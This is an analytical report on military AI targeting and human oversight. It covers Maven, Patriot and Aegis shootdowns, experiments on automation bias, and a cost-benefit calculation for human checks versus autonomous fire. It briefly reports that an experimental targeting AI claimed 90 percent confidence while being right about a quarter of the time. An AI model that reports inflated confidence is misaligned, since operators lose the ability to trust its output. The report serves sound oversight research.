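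Supporters of military AI hope that it will reduce civilian harm, since software can take in far more information than a person. The limited evidence from Maven's early use does not support this. Shabibi found no sign that Maven had reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces introduced it in December 2017. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* gives the Airwars counts.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
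|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If the number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven was not necessarily responsible for either increase. In the same period, the US government loosened its targeting rules for Somalia, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and made more use of private contractors.

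A 2019 strike in Syria illustrates how faster detection can lead to a mistake. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of their surveillance was on the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle.

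A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The strike killed his friends, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander couldn't tell who was inside from its presence near the raid. The Pentagon has kept secret how many other strikes in Iraq and Syria used Maven, so outsiders can't tell how often this happened.

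## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

A human check prevents an error only if the person notices it. In experiments, people have followed a machine's bad advice from less than a tenth to more than half of the time. The rate probably depended more on whether they could check the answer themselves than on how trusting they were. Air-defence operators often can't check the answer, because their screens mostly show the software's conclusions.

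### Why watching a machine is hard

In 2004 the commanding general at Fort Bliss, home of the US Army's air-defence school, asked how to keep a Patriot crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question led to the Army study of the 2003 shootdowns, as Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley, the psychologist who led the study, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on the system's automatic mode, but the warning had no effect. A specialist from the Army's own inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

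People get worse at spotting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them. According to the research gathered in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, nobody can keep watching efficiently for hours. A very reliable machine makes this harder because its operators hardly ever see it fail. Suppose an operator checks 50 identifications in a shift. If one in 100 is wrong, he encounters an error every other shift on average. If one in 10,000 is wrong, he encounters one every 200 shifts, and he may leave the job without ever seeing one.

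*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was. Watching a machine may therefore make people less attentive, even if they don't trust it much.

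Operators also lose skill when they no longer do the work themselves. Hawley argues that they take longer to notice that something is wrong, and then longer to take control. Simulator practice is of limited help, because the situations that call for skilled intervention are extreme and therefore the hardest to simulate. Routine sessions don't always develop the skills those situations require.

### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

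Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared the Army's and the Navy's air-defence systems in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. The systems are similar, but the two services have taught their crews to treat them very differently. Both systems can fire without human input if the crew selects that mode. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot.

On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might well be malfunctioning, and told sailors to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that didn't reply. But if time was short, they had to assume the contact was an enemy.

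Hawley blames the Army's training for much of what went wrong with Patriot. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Instructors concentrated on getting crews certified, which mostly meant completing set drills. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if somebody has to press the button.

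The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses were not much longer and that soldiers still left the job before mastering it. In operational tests, similar mistakes still happened when events did not follow the script.

The Navy's approach hasn't prevented disasters either. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, the crew had warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS *Stark*, the year before. It is hard to tell whether the crew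 distrusted Aegis or misread it under stress.

This comparison doesn't include error rates, so it can't show which service's crews make fewer mistakes. The crew of the *Gettysburg*, from the more sceptical service, still relied too much on their equipment in 2024.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It leads some people to act on wrong advice. Others miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, like the staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike. Researchers call the opposite mistake, rejecting sound advice, algorithm aversion. In air defence, it can let a missile through or, as with the Iranian airliner, kill people whom the machine had identified correctly.

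An overly suspicious reviewer can add more errors than he removes. Suppose a system makes 10,000 identifications and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches half of these removes 50 errors. If he also overrules 1 percent of the 9,900 correct identifications, he adds 99 errors, and the total rises from 100 to 149. Crews who are told to doubt the machine therefore also need some way of knowing when to doubt it.

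People may also be suspicious about the wrong things. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood right and wrong, though one called it "useful for intel". Identifying an aircraft is intelligence work, so someone who rejects a machine's moral advice might still believe it when it misidentifies an aircraft.

### Cadets and civilians

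Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the wing's taper, the shape of the wingtip, and the tail. Participants completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

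In most rounds, participants then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

The main results come from the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and attitudes toward it. The paper also gives figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but these are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

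Even the higher figures probably understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because they appear to include rounds in which the participant had already chosen the wrong answer and the AI agreed. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent. If their first answers were equally accurate in the real rounds, wrong advice made the cadets give up about one correct answer in ten, and the public more than one in three.

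The paper counts the cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44 percent of rounds and the public in 45 percent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to take good advice. But the number of rounds suggests that this count includes people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed, which isn't distrust. A rough estimate from the practice scores is that the cadets refused about half of the corrections they needed and the public about four in five. If so, the cadets were better at both rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice, but refusing good advice was the more common mistake in both groups.

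The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when its testing was described as still under way (4.6 percent). The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. In real life it would be, if the description were true, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. A reassuring label can mislead even careful people, as can inflated confidence scores like those of the US Air Force's experimental targeting AI.

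It is unclear why the cadets did better. Military training is a plausible reason, but the experiment didn't test it. The cadets volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey. They also knew much more about AI than the members of the public, and took part in 2025, three years after them.

The public's answers came from a larger survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. The results fit this idea. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25 percent for people with a middling background in AI, compared with 20 percent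 for those with the least and 16 percent for those with the most.

These percentages measure how often people changed their minds, and many of those changes were improvements because the advice was often right. The sample also included few experts, since only 25 people answered both knowledge questions perfectly.

People switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often when the AI was described as extensively tested. Self-confidence seems to have mattered more. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. It makes sense for someone who is bad at a task to take more advice, as long as the adviser is better at it.

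### When the evidence is gone

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave participants no way to check a robot's advice. In the first of two experiments, 135 people saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each image as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had before. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to launch a missile.

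Participants were right 72 percent of the time on their own. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54 percent, little better than chance. They changed their answers even though the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

The figures imply that participants abandoned about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones, so some memory of the image still guided them. Those who kept their answer had been more confident in it beforehand. Nobody told participants during the task whether they or the robot had been right, so they had no chance to learn that its advice was worthless.

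Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to make the decision feel serious, not to copy how the military identifies targets. But like the participants, an operator whose screen shows only a hostile symbol can't go back to the original evidence. The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, which may largely explain why they were so much harder to mislead. The two experiments also differed in other ways, and only one of them used a talking robot.

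### Experts under time pressure

Medicine offers better evidence about trained people doing their own work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later when shown an AI's estimates. Half of the images had a time limit.

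The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall. But experts dropped a correct assessment in favour of a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7 percent. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 percent. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger, because the experts relied more on the AI when they had to hurry. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

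The finding about larger errors applies poorly to friendly fire, because a crew either takes a friendly jet for a missile or doesn't, while a pathologist's estimate of a percentage can be slightly or badly wrong. It would apply better to a staff officer who has to estimate how many civilians are in a building. Rosbach and colleagues also cite mixed earlier research on time pressure, with people who were short of time relying more on automation in one study and less in another.

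Experts may be less prone to automation bias than many experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it and earned more by finishing quickly. When experts did a task that matched their real work, studies found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. A missile crew has far more reason to care about the answer than an online worker. However, other research has found complacency in experts as well as novices.

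None of these experiments reproduces the conditions of a night shift in a Patriot battery. The cadets answered a survey that took about 12 minutes, and their adviser was wrong so often that they had little time to grow complacent. A real crew may work for months, in fear of an attack, before the system makes a single error. That would probably make them worse than the cadets at catching it, though their training and colleagues might help.

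The survey results apply best to an analyst who reviews one proposed target at a time with the original image open. The accident investigations and Hawley's observations are more relevant to a crew with seconds to decide, because they concern trained operators using real equipment. However, they can't provide a success rate.

### When the reviewer sees only the machine's data

Suppose a machine is wrong in 1 percent of cases and a reviewer catches half of its errors. Half a percent of cases are then still wrong. This assumes that every error leaves some sign that the reviewer can see. A fuller version is

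remaining errors = machine's errors × (1 − V × C)

where V is the share of errors that show up in the information available to the reviewer, and C is the share of those that he notices and acts on. The table applies this to 10,000 cases, 100 of them wrong. The values of V are assumptions.

| What the reviewer can see | V | Errors left if he catches half of the visible ones | Errors left if he catches all of them |
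|---|---|---|---|
| Only the machine's display | 4% | 98 | 96 |
| The display and the raw sensor data | 50% | 75 | 50 |
| The display and a separate source, such as flight plans | 90% | 55 | 10 |

A half-attentive reviewer who sees only the machine's display misses nearly every error, and he would catch only two more if he concentrated perfectly. With a separate source to check, he would catch 43 more without paying any closer attention. Closer attention becomes useful once he has something to compare with the display.

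A commander gains very little by adding a second reviewer at the same screen, because both reviewers see the same information. An operator must have independent information and enough time to examine it before investigators can fairly criticise him for approving a launch without independent scrutiny, a criticism made in one account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown.

### What helps people notice errors

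Hawley wants crews to train on "tough cases", in which the system is wrong or the situation is ambiguous, so that they learn when to trust it and when to look again. An instructor could plant errors in an exercise. If one identification in 50 were wrong, an operator who checks 50 in a session would meet one error each session, instead of waiting 200 shifts for a real one.

Hawley's advice comes from decades of watching crews, not from a trial that compared crews trained with and without planted errors. It has some indirect support from a review of earlier research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. But a crew that meets too many false missiles in training may start to dismiss real ones. Exercises would therefore also need strange-looking tracks that turn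 out to be genuine, and instructors would have to count both the false tracks a crew accepts and the real ones it dismisses.

Explanations from the machine are a less dependable remedy. People seem to become more complacent when a reliable system doesn't explain its output. But Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. The most effective designs encouraged users to check the output themselves.

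For example, a display could label a track "matches the profile of a ballistic missile", which gives the operator nothing to test. If it showed a speed of 250 metres a second, he could see that the object was flying more like a jet. This could expose a bad classification but not a faulty measurement, because the speed comes from the same radar. To catch a faulty measurement, he would need another sensor or a call to someone who knows which aircraft are returning.

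Operators also need to know when part of the system isn't working. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an article from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, argues that training cannot make up for displays that hide the automation's status. A clear on-screen warning would have given the people on duty on the *Gettysburg* a reason to discount the missing IFF replies.

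Too many warnings can make a problem harder to identify, though. In 2009, ice on an Air France airliner over the Atlantic caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and it crashed. The system warned them of the stall, but it presented so many alerts at once that they found it extremely hard to work out what was happening. A warning about a broken IFF receiver would be of little use to a ship's crew if it appeared among twenty others during a missile attack.

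## When is a human check worth the delay?

A person who checks a target before a weapon fires may save a friendly aircraft, but the delay may let a missile through. Whether the check is worth the delay depends on how many alarms are real, how many errors the person catches, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### When to fire

Suppose a crew has one chance to fire at an unidentified object. Let p be the chance that the object is hostile, F the loss from hitting a friend, and L the loss from sparing an enemy. Assume that a shot always hits. Firing does harm only if the object is friendly, so the average loss from firing is (1 − p)F. Holding fire does harm only if the object is hostile, so the average loss from holding is pL. Firing is better when (1 − p)F is smaller than pL, which is the same as

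p > F / (F + L)

If shooting down a friendly jet and letting a missile hit the carrier are equally bad, the crew should fire when the object is more likely than not to be a missile. If the missile hit would be ten times as bad, the crew should fire whenever the chance of a missile is above 9 percent. In the rough calculation for the *Gettysburg*, a crew that knew its IFF was broken and its jets were returning would have put that chance at about 9 percent, so a captain who weighed the two mistakes this way might have been undecided even with the correct facts.

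A crew with several chances to fire can require stronger evidence for the early ones, because giving up one shot only slightly raises the chance that a missile gets through. If r is that increase, firing now is better than waiting when p exceeds F / (F + rL). The table assumes that L is ten times F, that each shot has a 70 percent chance of stopping a missile, and that the crew will know what the object is after waiting.

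| Shots still possible | Chance that a missile gets through if the crew gives one up | Fire now if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Three | rises from 2.7% to 9% | 61% |
| Two | rises from 9% to 30% | 32% |
| One | rises from 30% to 100% | 13% |

Early detection is therefore valuable for friendly pilots as well as for the ship.

### When a check pays

Now add a person who reviews each shot the system wants to take. Let c be the share of errors he catches, and d the added chance that an enemy gets through because of the delay or a wrong veto. The check saves (1 − p)cF on average and costs pdL, so it pays when

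(1 − p)cF > pdL

In the ninety-second example, the slower crew loses one of its three shots, which raises the chance that a missile gets through from 2.7 to 9 percent. If the reviewer also wrongly vetoes 4 percent of real missiles, the chance rises to 12.6 percent, so d is about 0.1.

The next table uses that value and again compares a war with nine missiles to one with 900. It assumes that the reviewer catches half of the errors and that both mistakes are equally bad.

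| | Nine missiles | 900 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 4.1 | 41 |
| Share of alarms that are real (p) | 69% | 96% |
| Shots at friends that the check prevents | about 2 | about 20 |
| Extra missiles that get through | 0.9 | 90 |
| Does the check pay? | Yes | No |

With these assumptions, the check is no longer worth the delay once more than 83 percent of alarms are real. In the larger war, it would be worth the delay only if it let through no more than about 2 percent of the missiles. In the smaller war, it can also stop being worth the delay if a missile hit is more than 2.3 times as bad as a lost jet, which could easily be the case with a chemical warhead.

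If few alarms are real, the crew may do better by not firing at all. In the earlier example, only 18 percent of alarms were real, and a crew with this reviewer would still fire at about 20 friendly aircraft to stop eight missiles. Firing would make sense only if the reviewer caught about 80 percent of the errors. A check that catches half of them is useful only when between 36 and 83 percent of alarms are real.

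That range disappears if the reviewer is poor enough. A reviewer who sees only the machine's display might catch 2 percent of its errors. If his check lets an extra tenth of the missiles through, it does harm at every value of p, because the crew would always do better either to fire without him or to hold fire. This arithmetic supports a Cipher Brief contributor's description of such rubber-stamping as the worst of both options.

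### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows p exactly, and the machine's estimate may be badly wrong. The US Air Force's experimental targeting AI reported 90 percent confidence but was right only a quarter of the time. In the example above, a crew that believed the reported confidence would fire without a check, but would hold fire if it knew the AI's actual accuracy.

Someone also has to choose F and L. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* argues that AI could make such choices more open, because commanders would have to set the weights beforehand and the system could log them for review. A person deciding in three seconds under fire leaves no record of the weights they used. Logging is an advantage, but it doesn't ensure that the weights are good. Many officers would probably hesitate to write down how many friendly pilots' lives a radar is worth, although the settings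 of an automatic system already imply an answer.

The formula treats each shot separately, so it doesn't account for a shared fault that could cause many wrong launches before anyone stops them. It also ignores the value of the interceptor, which is wasted if the target is a flock of birds.

A probability alone can't establish whether an attack is lawful. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains that a tank is a military object by its nature, but many other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. An attacker must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For example, being 99 percent sure that a building holds an enemy radio does not settle whether destroying the flats above it would be excessive.

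Someone must also answer for the attack. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind several of the experiments on automation bias, points out in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that American and international law in effect require human responsibility for any weapon, even a bow and arrow. That doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The Cipher Brief article argues that when an operator can't really verify the machine's decision, more of the responsibility belongs to the developers, testers and commanders who decided what the machine could do. If a reviewer catches no errors, investigators still have someone to name, but it would be unfair to hold that person solely responsible.

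### The case for removing the person

The best argument for removing the human check is that a large attack can leave too little time for approvals. In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, said he wanted systems that could identify a threat and select the right interceptor or jammer by themselves. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. He expected that enemy drone swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm current defences.

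Suppose 50 drones arrive within two minutes and each approval takes eight seconds. One operator can approve 15 shots, and the other 35 get through unless someone else stops them. Four operators could keep up, but if a proper check took 20 seconds, the base would need nine. Few outposts could keep nine trained people at their screens day and night.

Automatic fire is also already in use at close range. The Phalanx gun, which protects ships from fast incoming objects, can find and shoot at them without human permission. In a report on human control over autonomous weapons, CNA (2018) accepts that automatic identification improves defence against supersonic sea-skimming missiles because there is so little time to react.

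Companies that sell drone defences want to reduce human involvement further. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a September 2026 panel where Michael Hiatt of the company Epirus described humans who are "in the loop" at first but eventually start the process and then stay outside it. Hiatt had an obvious commercial interest, but he fairly pointed out that directed-energy weapons, which damage drones with a beam, have a low cost per shot and save scarce interceptors. A false alarm over an empty field would therefore waste very little, but the beam could still damage a friendly drone.

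Enemy jamming can make approval impossible. Harper (2026) reports in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces must expect to be "hunted by autonomous systems, jammed across the spectrum". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation favours human approval but calls jamming the strongest operational case for autonomy. A weapon that needs approval and has lost its link can't attack either a wrong target or an enemy, so whether it should fire alone depends on the first rule, p > F / (F + L).

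When jamming prevents a human check, it may be better to fire if the targets are aircraft on an enemy airfield, far from any friendly unit. Near the front line, the jamming may also have blocked the position reports that show which vehicles are friendly. Nobody could call the weapon back either, a danger the group stresses.

An enemy may also choose not to wait for human checks. A contributor to The Cipher Brief warns that if one side lets machines decide and the other waits for people, the first will act orders of magnitude faster. His figures come mostly from computer security, where attackers now exploit newly published software flaws within days or hours, and he concedes that lethal decisions are harder.

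An enemy's faster decisions don't always leave the defender less time to respond. If the enemy orders a missile launch in one second instead of a minute, the missile still takes 90 seconds to reach the ship. Speed matters much more when two sides have found each other and the first to shoot will probably win, or when an enemy can send a second wave before the defenders have reassigned their weapons.

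Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has used Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, to argue for automation. Part of the shield would be in space, and he told Pirate Wires that it was impractical to station people there to find and hit a missile in the 90 seconds available. On the All-In podcast, quoted in The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, he called an automatic response low-risk because it would happen in space. If no friendly craft is nearby, F is tiny, and firing makes sense even on weak evidence. But the operator could sit on the ground. Whether he would have time to approve the shot depends on how long the signal and the interceptor take, and public descriptions of the project don't include enough detail to tell.

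Michael also presented Anthropic with the case of a nuclear missile heading for the United States, according to an official cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). With L that large, almost any delay that lets more missiles through is unacceptable. This supports automatic interception but not automatic retaliation, because after a false alarm an interceptor would do little damage, while retaliation could start a nuclear war.

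### Missiles, aircraft and buildings

These arguments for speed are stronger for some targets than for others. Michael himself said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. The table applies the formula to three kinds of engagement. All values of p and d are assumptions, and the reviewer again catches half the errors.

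| Per 1,000 engagements | p | d | Wrong attacks prevented | Enemies spared | The check pays if F is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in a mass attack | 96% | 10% | 20 | 96 | 4.8 times L |
| Unidentified aircraft | 50% | 2% | 250 | 10 | 0.04 times L |
| Planned strikes on buildings | 99.9% | 1% | 0.5 | 10 | 20 times L |

In a mass missile attack, a human check is worth the delay only if a friendly loss is nearly five times as bad as a missile hit, or worse. Gainey's argument is strongest here. But commanders can change settings during a war. The captain of an Aegis ship could use its automatic mode during a raid and go back to approving each shot afterward. The captain would have to make sure everyone knew which mode was on, because confusion about the mode contributed to the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown.

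An unidentified aircraft usually leaves the crew more time to check. They can call it by radio, ask another unit about it, or send a fighter to look. Checking then prevents many wrong attacks and the delay does little harm, which is a good reason to use Patriot's manual mode against aircraft. Cruise missiles are harder to handle because they can fly much like aircraft but leave far less time.

Software assigns each object to a row, and it put the Tornado in the wrong one. A rule that allows automatic fire at missiles is therefore safe only if the system requires evidence that a friendly jet couldn't produce, such as a speed or height no aircraft can reach. CNA expects autonomous weapons to cause fewer civilian deaths in air defence than in cities, but warns that friendly fire remains a risk in air defence.

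Small drones don't fit into one row. If the only friendly objects nearby are cheap drones, a mistake does little harm and automatic fire is easy to justify. If a helicopter full of soldiers may pass through, F is much larger. Gainey's remarks were less one-sided than the headline. He thought bringing more sensors, intelligence and people to the job mattered more than relying on autonomy alone.

For planned strikes, a human check can be worth the delay even when the error rate is so low that the check removes only one wrong target in every 2,000 and wrongly spares 20 real ones. Planners can usually hit a wrongly spared building the next day, so the loss L from sparing it is small, while the harm F from a wrong strike may be the deaths of children in a school. The main burden of the delay is staff time. At 30 minutes per target, reviewers would work 1,000 hours for each wrong strike they prevented,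 or about two twelve-hour days for 40 people. L is larger for a mobile launcher, because planners may never find it again if they spare it.

### Six ways to build in a check

Designers can add human control before an attack, at the moment of firing, or after the first shots. The options prevent different mistakes.

| Design | What it can prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | Any error the reviewer can recognise, including the first | Missiles get through if approvals fall behind |
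| A veto period before automatic fire | Errors the operator notices in time | A short delay, and wrong shots when he is overloaded |
| Limits on area, time and target type | Attacks outside the limits | Real targets outside them escape |
| A cap on shots before renewed approval | Repeats of an error | Pauses during a heavy attack |
| Return to manual when IFF or data links fail | Automatic fire at friends who can't identify themselves | An enemy can slow the defence by jamming it |
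| Uncrewed systems that wait | Mistaken self-defence | Lost machines, and harm to anything they protect |

Of these options, only approval lets a person judge every shot, but that person needs a minimum amount of time. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defences that must respond immediately. The group argues that people need about three seconds to understand a situation even minimally, and that they understand little more after about seven.

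One of the studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, so the numbers may not apply to people watching a radar screen. Five seconds may be enough to notice something odd, but it is hardly enough to phone anyone about it. The group also says the Patriot operator in the Tornado shootdown had less than ten seconds, whereas the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, a five-second minimum would have changed nothing that night, because the crew already had longer than that.

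The delay itself can be acceptable. In the ninety-second example, adding five seconds before the first launch still leaves the faster crew three shots, with the last intercept 3 km from the ship. If the crew waits five seconds before every launch, the third intercept happens only 1.4 km away. Against a supersonic missile that leaves 20 seconds to respond, one five-second wait uses a quarter of the time.

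A veto period works better than approval when operators can't keep up with real missiles. Suppose they reach only 60 percent of the alarms in the war with 900 missiles and 41 false alarms. If every shot needs approval, 360 missiles go unanswered. With a veto period, the system fires at those missiles, but also at about 16 unchecked friendly aircraft. In a quiet week the operators should reach every alarm, so there is little reason to risk firing at unchecked aircraft.

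Limits set beforehand add no delay at the moment of firing. CNAS (2021) describes munitions that already work this way. A person chooses a group of targets, a missile releases smaller guided weapons above it, and each weapon picks one target from the group. Time limits matter because friendly forces move. If a friendly vehicle enters the area once every ten hours on average, a weapon that searches for half an hour has a 5 percent chance of meeting one. The chance rises to 22 percent for a search of two and a half hours and 91 percent for a full day. These figures assume that the vehicles arrive at random, and the risk could be higher for a friendly unit that nobody warned.

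A cap can't save the first victim, but it limits the damage from a fault that would otherwise repeat. If ten batteries could each launch 12 missiles in a minute, a cap of two per battery would limit the total to 20 instead of 120. A cap of two shared by all ten would stop them sooner, but it requires a working link between the batteries. The cap also has to fit the attack. At the air base in Jordan, where American forces fired about 82 interceptors, a cap of ten would have required eight renewals during one raid.

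When the IFF is broken, a missing reply is not evidence that an aircraft is hostile. An automatic return to manual addresses this problem, but only if the system detects the fault. The *Gettysburg*'s IFF was partly working and sometimes displayed outdated replies, so a test of whether it was switched on might have found nothing wrong. A better test would be to query a friendly aircraft whose position the crew already knows, such as the ship's own helicopter.

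Manual control wouldn't have saved the jet either, since the captain made the decision himself. The crew would also have needed to be told why the mode had changed. An enemy who knows that jamming forces the defence into manual mode can jam it just before a mass attack. One compromise would be to keep automatic fire during jamming only for objects that no friendly aircraft could resemble.

### Letting the machine take the risk

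In a 2019 report for CNA, Larry Lewis proposes reducing the need to hurry. Soldiers often attack civilians or friendly forces because they believe they are about to be attacked. An uncrewed system could wait or move closer despite the danger until it is clearer whether the threat is real. Lewis calls this tactical patience, and Brookings presents it as a way to expose machines to danger before soldiers or civilians.

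This lowers L in the firing rule. If sparing an enemy may lead to as many deaths among a crew as a mistaken attack would cause on the other side, F and L are equal and the threshold is 50 percent. If it would lead only to the loss of a machine, and that loss is a hundredth as bad, the threshold rises to 99 percent. A robot guarding a port could warn an approaching boat and try to disable it before using lethal force, even at the risk of being blown up.

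Waiting for a human check works best for a system that defends only itself. An uncrewed launcher that protects a city can't wait as long, because the people in the city bear the risk of the delay. Even a machine without a crew may be too valuable to lose, as a Patriot radar would have been in 2003.

Lewis also suggests that commanders who won't accept the risk of unsupervised attacks can program an uncrewed weapon beforehand to return to a set place or carry out a secondary mission if jamming cuts it off. This gives up the original target, but it avoids both an unsupervised attack and a drone that circles until it runs out of fuel.

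Experience with remotely piloted drones suggests that giving people more time to check does not always prevent mistakes. Drone crews were in no danger and could often watch for hours, yet according to CNA's 2018 report, drones in Afghanistan had ten times the rate of civilian-casualty incidents of crewed aircraft. The finding applied to one period, and CNA attributed the higher rate to complicated command arrangements and poor information sharing.

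In February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The vehicles drove to a point about 12 km from American troops, and the crew thought they were about to attack. Imagery analysts reported that there were children in the vehicles, but the crew did not pass this on to the troops. Helicopters fired on the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties. There was plenty of time and the drone was at no risk, so waiting longer would have helped only if the analysts' report had reached the people making the decision.

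### Checking before the alarm

Checks made before an emergency avoid much of the tradeoff because they improve identification without delaying the shot. After a series of deadly mistakes in Afghanistan, international forces began studying what normal activity looked like in an area and placing snipers in advance, so that troops would have less need for air strikes and artillery. CNA reports that the forces then caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent loss of effectiveness or rise in their own casualties.

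That evidence comes from comparing operations over time, so other changes in the war may have contributed. Patrols in Afghanistan also had more time than an air-defence crew has. But CNA found friendly fire easier to reduce than civilian casualties, because friendly forces can tell one another where they are.

Several earlier checks could have helped prevent the F/A-18 shootdown. According to CNA, an American early-warning plane had tracked the two Navy jets and reported them as friendly when they flew into Patriot's coverage. Patriot tracked them too, but as unknown objects, and nobody connected its tracks with the plane's report. Planners also had not set up safe corridors for the jets' return. Matching the tracks when the jets entered Patriot's coverage might have prevented the mistake without using any of the seconds the crew had left once one of them appeared as a missile.

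## What do current rules require?

A rule on military AI can require a person to approve an attack, or it can require that the person has enough time and information to judge it. Requiring approval alone would have changed little in the worst recent cases, because officers approved the strike on the school in Minab and the captain of the *Gettysburg* himself decided to fire. None of the rules below fully requires both approval and enough time and information to judge the attack.

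| Rule | Must a person approve each attack? | Must that person have enough time and information? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | No | Partly. Weapons must allow "appropriate" judgment, with no minimum time |
| US targeting doctrine of April 2026 | It describes approval as current practice | No. Checking the intelligence behind a target is optional |
| Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets | No | No. They encourage verification and monitoring |
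| Presidential memorandum of June 2026 | No | No. People must be able to monitor and correct AI systems |
| Law of armed conflict | No | As far as feasible, to protect civilians |
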